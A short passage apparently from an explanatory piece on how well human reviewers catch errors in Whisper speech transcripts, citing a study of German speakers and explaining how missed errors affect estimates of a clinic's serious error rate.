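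Reviewers can also miss errors. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while listening to the audio once, without replay. They removed 47% of the errors on average. Underlining low-confidence words made no significant difference. Participants removed 48% of the errors at a balanced threshold and 45% when the program underlined more words. At the balanced threshold, they were more likely to change underlined words, but their transcripts were no more accurate overall.

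Reviewers who can replay the audio should do better. But if they catch only half of the serious errors, finding none in 300 transcripts supports an upper limit of about 2% on the serious error rate, not 1%. A clinic can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by having two people independently check some of the same transcripts and counting the errors that only one of them found.
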